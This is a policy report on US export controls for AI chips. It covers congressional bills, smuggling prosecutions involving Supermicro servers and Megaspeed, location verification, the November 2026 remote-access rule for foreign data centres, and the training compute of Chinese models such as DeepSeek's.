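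Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objects to how the administration made the decision. He told Kessler in July that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip" in wider negotiations with China. As evidence, Meeks noted that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding back more than 100 proposed listings, including one for the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions. Kessler answered that enforcing the existing list was important. The pause fits Meeks's account better than it fits a purely technical review of which chips are dangerous, though it does not prove that Washington traded the H200 for anything in particular.

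### The AI Overwatch Act

Some members of Congress want to take part of this decision away from the administration. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. The bill covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence for a country of concern and certify that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution.

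That power would be difficult to use, because the President can veto a joint resolution and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to block one. The notification might still matter, because officials would have to defend each licence to the committees before the chips were exported. So far, Kessler has given Congress a list of H200 applications, but it is confidential.

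The version that Congress is now considering is more direct and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If it became law in December 2026, the bar would last until at least June 2028. Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the immediate effect on China's supply would be small. But BIS can change its review policy overnight, as it did for the H200, and a statutory bar would prevent it from doing the same for Blackwell.

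WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had got the act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good place to attach measures that might fail alone. The House passed its version of this year's bill by only 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include the act in the final text, along with the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

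The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December. It contains all three acts, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, and it still needed final votes in both chambers. Some feared that linking it to a temporary spending measure could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

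## Smuggled chips and enforcement

Chinese buyers have also obtained controlled Nvidia chips without a licence, through brokers and front companies in the United States and Southeast Asia. Nobody knows how many, but US prosecutors have described shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the best-known estimate for 2024 ranges from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. BIS has very few officers abroad to look for smuggled chips, so Congress is considering a law that would require exporters to build a location check into the chips.

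### Operation Gatekeeper

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $27,000 a chip, that is about 6,000 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that one shipment, described as "Computer Servers", left for Singapore in November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong without the required licence.

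Hsu's plea does not resolve the charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, or Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that each man conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. They say that intermediaries bought the chips by claiming to have customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand. They also accuse Yuan of discussing a false story to persuade the authorities to release detained goods.

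The department did not explain what first alerted investigators. In one early step, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. The authorities eventually seized more than $50 million worth of chips. Even if all of them came from Hsu's scheme, they would make up only about a third of its value. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

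The department announced the operation on 8 December 2025 and called exports of the H100 and H200 to China "strictly prohibited". On the same day, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The statements are legally compatible because Hsu had no licence, but they make it harder for a prosecutor to argue to a jury that an H200 in China is a serious danger in itself.

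### The Supermicro case

A much larger case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's co-founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers contained H200s and B200s, and that prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

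The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely stated that it would use them itself, and that a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of the company's purchases. Prosecutors say a "massive" amount reached China but give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there.

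The defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Supermicro's compliance staff audited one of these warehouses in August 2025, and some of the replicas were later displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. If the allegation is true, inspectors could not confirm that a server was where its owner said it was by counting boxes or reading serial numbers.

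Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a wider indictment that added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. They accuse him of financing purchases and helping to arrange the shipments. They also allege that he owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, but none of the allegations in the case has yet been tried in court.

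Prosecutors in Florida have brought a third, far smaller case against four people who allegedly exported Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that about 400 A100s got through and that the authorities stopped later shipments of newer chips.

In all three cases, the sale looked lawful to the manufacturer because the stated customer was in a permitted place. The false statement was about who would end up with the goods. American export law relies heavily on sellers to find out who the final recipient is, even though sellers make more sales when they ask fewer questions.

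### Megaspeed

The December indictment also describes dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore and formerly one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split from a Chinese games company in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products.

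The size of these purchases does not prove that anyone broke the law. A Singaporean company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia or Indonesia and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet without breaking the rules then in force. Investigators therefore need to know whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were, and whether anyone in China really controlled the company.

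The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that the department's agents visited the company in Singapore with local police in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the investigation.

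BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would be involved in diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

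In the new indictment, prosecutors allege that Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. They say Shao worked on Megaspeed's behalf with an executive they call "Owner-1". Farrell notes that this executive's career matches that of Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. Prosecutors have not charged Huang or Megaspeed.

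Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible census would be valuable evidence because it would show whether the company can account for its chips.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show some of its equipment during inspections. According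 to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and large Nvidia customer, helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed has said it complies with the law, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

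### Estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate is probabilistic and draws on press reports of individual deals and other indirect evidence.

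The median is an informed guess rather than a count. Press reports cover only the deals that reporters hear about, which pushes the estimate down. Other errors push it up, because brokers exaggerate their stock, some reported deals fall through, and chips that pass between brokers may be counted twice. The median depends on the researchers' judgements of how large each of these errors was.

The range is wide enough to matter for policy. Its low end, 10,000 chips, is less than the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and its high end, 140,000, is almost nine times the number Meta used. Because the chips went to many different buyers, even 140,000 would not amount to nine clusters of that size.

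Later evidence concerns particular deals and periods. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. A server with eight H200s or B200s cost roughly $250,000 to $500,000, so dollar figures can be converted into approximate numbers of chips:

| Source | Period | Value | Chips (approx.) |
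|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS estimate | 2024 | Not stated in dollars | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Hsu's guilty plea, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | 6,000 |
| Supermicro indictment (alleged) | About three weeks in spring 2025 | $510 million | 8,000 to 16,000 |
| Financial Times | Three months in 2025 | $1 billion | 16,000 to 32,000 |

The rows may overlap, so adding them up could count some chips twice. They make the bottom of the CNAS range look too low as a guide to 2025, because if the Supermicro allegation is true, a single network moved about that many chips in three weeks. The figures don't confirm the median, since nobody knows whether that network was typical or by far the largest.

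### BIS's capacity to check

BIS has few resources for enforcing export controls. Its budget was $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Supermicro case alone cost more than ten times that. BIS has about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and according to the CNAS study, only one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

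These officers and visiting agents carry out "end-use checks", visiting foreign buyers to confirm that they have the goods and are using them as promised. BIS completed about 1,500 checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, a total that includes checks on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts and machine tools, as well as chips. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation, and a check can establish at most what was in the building that day.

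More funding for enforcement would help, especially for agents who can trace a suspicious order through customs records and bank transfers. The threat of a long prison sentence probably deters some people too. But the suspects in China are mostly beyond the reach of American courts, and a conviction doesn't recover the chips. Prosecutors charged Liaw ten months after the shipments they described, which is long enough to train a large model.

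### How location verification works

The Chip Security Act, which negotiators have included in the annual defence bill, would shift part of this work from inspectors to the hardware. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. His version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have location verification before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised location or tampered with. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

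Satellite positioning is a poor fit, because its signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed measuring signal delay instead, the method that BIS later suggested to data centre operators under the AI Diffusion Rule. It works in four steps:

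1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and the random number, which shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

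Maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. The 450-kilometre limit assumes that signals travel at the speed of light. In optical fibre they travel at only about two-thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably much closer.

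A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network. The method can prove only that a chip is near a server, not that it is far from one. The servers also have to be close enough to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out, and the chip's own processing time could use up much of that.

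This check would have worked well against the trick that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. A replica can carry a genuine serial number, but it lacks the chip's key. If the real servers were in China, they would respond too slowly or not at all.

A chip that doesn't respond may be switched off or broken, so inspectors would still have to investigate, though they would know which chips to look at first. Someone who extracted a chip's key could use another device to respond from the approved location. The check also doesn't cover chips that have already been smuggled, unless their owners install new software. It shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting the chip from abroad.

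### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no "kill switches" or backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to disable or enter them. He wrote that hackers and hostile governments would look for any such feature, and that its existence would damage trust in American technology. This is a good argument against a remote off switch, which would give a successful attacker control of many data centres at once. It is weaker against a location check, which only needs the chip to sign a message. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already prove their identity with a built-in key.

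Nvidia has since developed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which Jensen Huang told senators would help detect and prevent smuggling. The remaining dispute is largely about whether location checks should be compulsory. Smugglers have a strong reason not to install a voluntary tool, although it is useful to honest data centre owners who want to track their chips.

Chinese regulators raised the same fear of tracking and remote shutdown when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. If the law required location checks, Nvidia would find it harder to reassure them, and Chinese buyers would have another reason to prefer Huawei. This matters little for chips that Washington wants to keep out of China anyway, but more for licensed chips such as the H200 and for sales to countries that fear American surveillance. Exporters could reduce the problem by publishing the software for inspection and reporting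 only whether a chip is inside an approved region.

### Verifying how developers use chips

Some researchers have proposed using hardware to check compliance with AI safety rules as well. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggested that each chip should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was processing. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. A developer that had trained a model in secret would have no records of permitted training that matched.

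Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a developer secretly used half of a 16,000-chip cluster for a run of that size, a random check of ten chips would miss every chip involved only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰).

In their 2025 work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed attaching a secure processor to each AI chip that could verify how the chip was being used and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Two governments that distrusted each other could then check compliance with an agreement without seeing each other's models. Nobody has yet shown that such a device would resist tampering by a government with thousands of the chips and years to take them apart.

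The Chip Security Act would require much less than this. A location check doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or forecasting the weather, and even Shavit's fingerprints would show only how much computing a developer had used for a model, not whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities. But any system for monitoring training through chips depends on knowing where the chips are. Shavit's inspectors would miss the 8,000 H100s in the example if the chips were in an undeclared data centre, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that roughly 8,000 or more chips, each more powerful than an H100, went to China in three weeks.

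## Renting chips abroad and the remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully use advanced AI chips over the internet by renting computing time from a data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia or Japan, even though sellers needed a licence to send it those chips. A BIS rule now requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also requires a licence for many shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

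### Why renting was not an export

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology. If an American company ships servers to a data centre in Malaysia, it exports them to the Malaysian operator. A customer in Shanghai who logs in to those servers receives only a service. The customer uploads a program and data, the servers run it, and the customer downloads the results.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software, which foreigners could use on American servers as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

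Renting a chip is nearly as good as owning one for training a model. When training ends, the customer can copy the weights to China and run the model on whatever chips it has there. BIS never enforced its one control on model weights, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. However, the operator can cut the customer off, and the training data may be too large to send over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases.

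### A rental in Indonesia

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker that Inspur partly owns. Aivres sold 32 server racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which made them available to INF Tech.

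Inspur was on the Entity List, but BIS cannot add a US company such as Aivres to it. Exporting the chips to Indonesia did not yet require a licence, and Indosat was not a Chinese company. INF Tech was Chinese but never received a chip.

Each rack holds 72 chips, so the cluster had 2,304. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which gives the cluster a total of about 83 million. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half. The cluster was substantial for a company that needed a licence to buy even one Blackwell chip, though it was not a frontier cluster by 2025 standards.

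### Earlier attempts to close the gap

BIS asked the public about remote access in its October 2023 rule. The Commerce Department made the first detailed proposal in January 2024, relying on emergency economic powers instead of ECRA. The proposal covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, along with their foreign resellers.

These companies would have had to verify the identity and ownership of their foreign customers and keep records such as physical addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models.

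The proposal was closer to AI safety regulation than most export controls are, because the duty to report depended partly on what a model might be able to do. But it would not have limited rentals, and Indosat would have had nothing to report, since it was a foreign company with its own servers. The department had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on training runs.

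In September 2024, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have amended ECRA to give BIS direct power over remote access. The Senate did not pass it, and the House passed a new version in January 2026.

BIS meanwhile took smaller steps. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted rentals for frontier training. When BIS abandoned it in May 2025, the agency warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for a Chinese customer to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covered few ordinary rentals, since most customers are commercial and suppliers rarely know what a model is for. The H200 rule of January 2026 also restricted remote use, but only of chips bought under its licences.

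### How section 744.24 works

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Wiley Rein points out that it narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing. Renting a chip still isn't an export in itself, but BIS controls the chip's delivery according to what the data centre will do with it.

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including Russia and Iran, but Chinese companies are by far the most important customers. The requirement covers the chips in 3A090 and the computers that contain them, so it does not apply to the H20. It also covers indirect access, so a data centre operator can't avoid it by renting out compute through a reseller.

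Under the EAR, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects exporters and data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A supplier also cannot rely on the de minimis rule because, according to Morrison Foerster, a covered US-origin chip remains under the control even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own product.

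The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,824, so the limit in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758

The same division gives the limits for other chips:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 573 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about four years to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so the limit is strict by that standard. It looks looser for DeepSeek's V3, a strong model from December 2024. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which is about five months on 758 of them.

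The limit applies to capacity, whereas a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations applies to the total arithmetic in a training run. A Chinese company may therefore use 700 H200s for years, but its supplier may need a licence to provide 1,000 for a week.

Operators also have to count across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise a company could spread one large cluster over several buildings. Suppose that an operator in Japan has bought or is buying H200s:

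| What the operator does | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI company | Yes (15.8 million TPP) |
| Plans to rent it 500 | No (7.9 million TPP) |
| Plans to rent it 500 at each of two linked sites | Yes (15.8 million TPP in total) |
| Plans to rent 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for recommending products | No, because of an exception |
| Moves 1,000 from a Japanese bank to a Chinese AI company a year after buying them | Yes, and the operator must apply |

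The last row covers chips that have already left the United States. Moving them can count as an in-country transfer, and BIS applies the control to whoever makes the transfer, even if that party had no role in the original sale.

The exception in the fourth row is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The rule makes few other distinctions based on how the compute is used. For example, a Chinese hospital that analyses scans on rented chips counts towards the limit in the same way as a company that trains language models.

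BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, so it can let a Chinese company rent Blackwell chips in Osaka even though an application to ship them to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial.

Data centres already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This is a short period, since a licence decision can itself take 90 days or more. Those without a licence by then "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's main threat against existing rentals is to withhold the next generation of chips. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

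### The five-country requirement

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS says the five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

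The requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian or French competitor needs one. But the exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. If Microsoft rented 1,000 H200s in Johor to a Chinese AI company, section 744.24 would apply to it as it would to any other company.

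The case for singling out Southeast Asia is fairly strong. The servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went through a company there, and BIS had just put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. But Singapore and Malaysia had already acted. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly buying servers under false pretences, and Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025. Officials in either country could reasonably ask what more they would have to do to get their country off the list.

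Brazil is harder to explain from the public record, since none of the large smuggling cases involves it. One possible reason is that TikTok announced a very large data centre project there in December 2025. But much of TikTok's computing goes into recommending videos, a use that BIS exempts from the data centre control.

Companies in countries outside the five have also supplied Chinese companies. Prosecutors allege that a Japanese front company bought more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had access to about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka through a Japanese company, Datasection. Those chips would total 540 million TPP, 45 times the new limit. Section 744.24 also applies in Japan, so Japan's omission from the five matters less for rentals than for smuggling, since smugglers can move to another country faster than BIS can add it.

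Smugglers could also abuse the exclusion for American companies. Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in 2025, was a Texas company. An American front company with a warehouse in Singapore could claim the exclusion, and BIS would have to spot the false claim in the monthly reports.

BIS has threatened governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion of the rule, Washington may restrict imports from it, require more licences for chips or downgrade its status under the export rules. For Malaysia or Thailand, restrictions on their exports to the United States could cost far more than losing a few data centres.

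### Whether earlier rentals were legal

In the new rule, BIS also comments on whether past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access to AI chips were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". Under the EAR, nobody may service or use an item they know was exported illegally, so a finding that past sales broke the law could expose data centre operators, maintenance companies and customers to liability, as well as the original sellers.

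The government could rely on the wording of the October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips going abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. If a data centre bought its chips for a single Chinese tenant, a prosecutor might argue that the seller had exported them for that tenant. The Indonesian deal would be a natural case for testing this argument, because INF Tech was the customer for the whole cluster.

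Most of the evidence suggests that the earlier rules did not cover rentals. The example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text is a Chinese cloud or data server provider located abroad, which is a company that has the chips itself. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had told the industry that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which would be an odd description if the old ones already covered rentals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and the word "loophole" usually implies that a practice was legal.

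In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS also said that bona fide data centre operators that otherwise follow the EAR need not stop using or servicing the chips they have (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*). The government would probably struggle to punish an ordinary rental from before November 2026. It would have a better case if a Chinese company secretly controlled the data centre, because the old rule clearly covered that.

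### Enforcement and the effect on cloud companies

A rental leaves nothing for customs officers to intercept, and BIS has very few officers in the region to visit data centres. The customer can also rent through a company in Singapore to hide its identity, or move its headquarters there, as Manus, an AI company that began in China, did in 2025. If neither the headquarters nor the ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, the company's compute does not count towards the limit, even if most of its engineers work in Beijing.

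The exception for recommender systems makes checking harder. An operator can usually see how busy its chips are and how much data moves between them, but not what the calculations are for. Many companies now build recommender systems from the same kind of neural network as language models, so the two can look alike to the operator. A customer could also rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

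A Chinese company could also get around the limit by splitting its contract. It could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 in all without any operator crossing the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because rival companies' buildings don't usually have fast links between them. But it could use the chips to run finished models, or to have those models write the trial answers that developers use in later training.

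The rule also does not appear to cover data centres in the United States, because it applies to exports, reexports and foreign transfers, and delivering a chip to an American data centre is a domestic sale. A Chinese company could still try to rent chips in Virginia from an American cloud provider. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify such a customer and report a very large training run.

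Enforcement should work better against large operators than against small ones. A data centre stays in one place, has contracts and bank records, and constantly needs new chips. Its owner also has much more to lose than a smuggler with a warehouse. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Osaka would be difficult to hide. A large operator that wants Nvidia's next generation will probably apply for a licence or drop its Chinese customers, and either outcome serves BIS's purpose.

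Much of the burden falls on honest cloud companies. A large provider's sites are nearly always connected, so BIS might treat them as one linked data centre. A provider that rented 20 H200s to small Chinese businesses at each of 40 sites would then be supplying 800 chips and would exceed the limit, even though no customer was large enough to train an advanced model.

Read literally, the control covers all chips for use in any data centre that supplies Chinese companies above the limit, including chips meant for other customers. The provider might therefore need a licence for servers it intends to rent to a Japanese bank. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau. That would be expensive, because cloud companies make money by moving work to whichever chips are free, and some may decide that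 their Chinese customers aren't worth the trouble.

These problems may partly reflect how the government wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the applications.

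The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are counted to be key issues. Operators that already exceed the threshold will have 29 days left after comments close to obtain a licence, so most will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change either provision.

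## How Chinese developers trained models under the controls

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong AI models since the chip controls began. By one broad measure, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American one in early December 2026. Two leading developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, trained their earlier models on a chip that Nvidia had legally sold in China. Their newest models show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which nobody may send to a Chinese company without a licence. The controls have probably slowed both companies, but how much is hard to tell.

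### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip with slowed connections that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Nearly all of the 2.788 million chip-hours went into pretraining, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives:

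6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method to arrive at 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and concludes that DeepSeek followed the normal relation between a model's size and the computation needed to train it. DeepSeek made good use of that relation, though. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took more than ten times as many operations to train, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges its performance to be comparable to V3's or worse.

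DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, which is the chip-hours used in one successful training run multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek acknowledged that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries. A company that had to buy the cluster at, say, $25,000 a chip would have paid more than $50 million before training anything.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026, and China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) reported an upgrade that August. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

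6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three times as much compute as V3 used, but only a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The figure excludes the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding and then trained a single model to imitate them.

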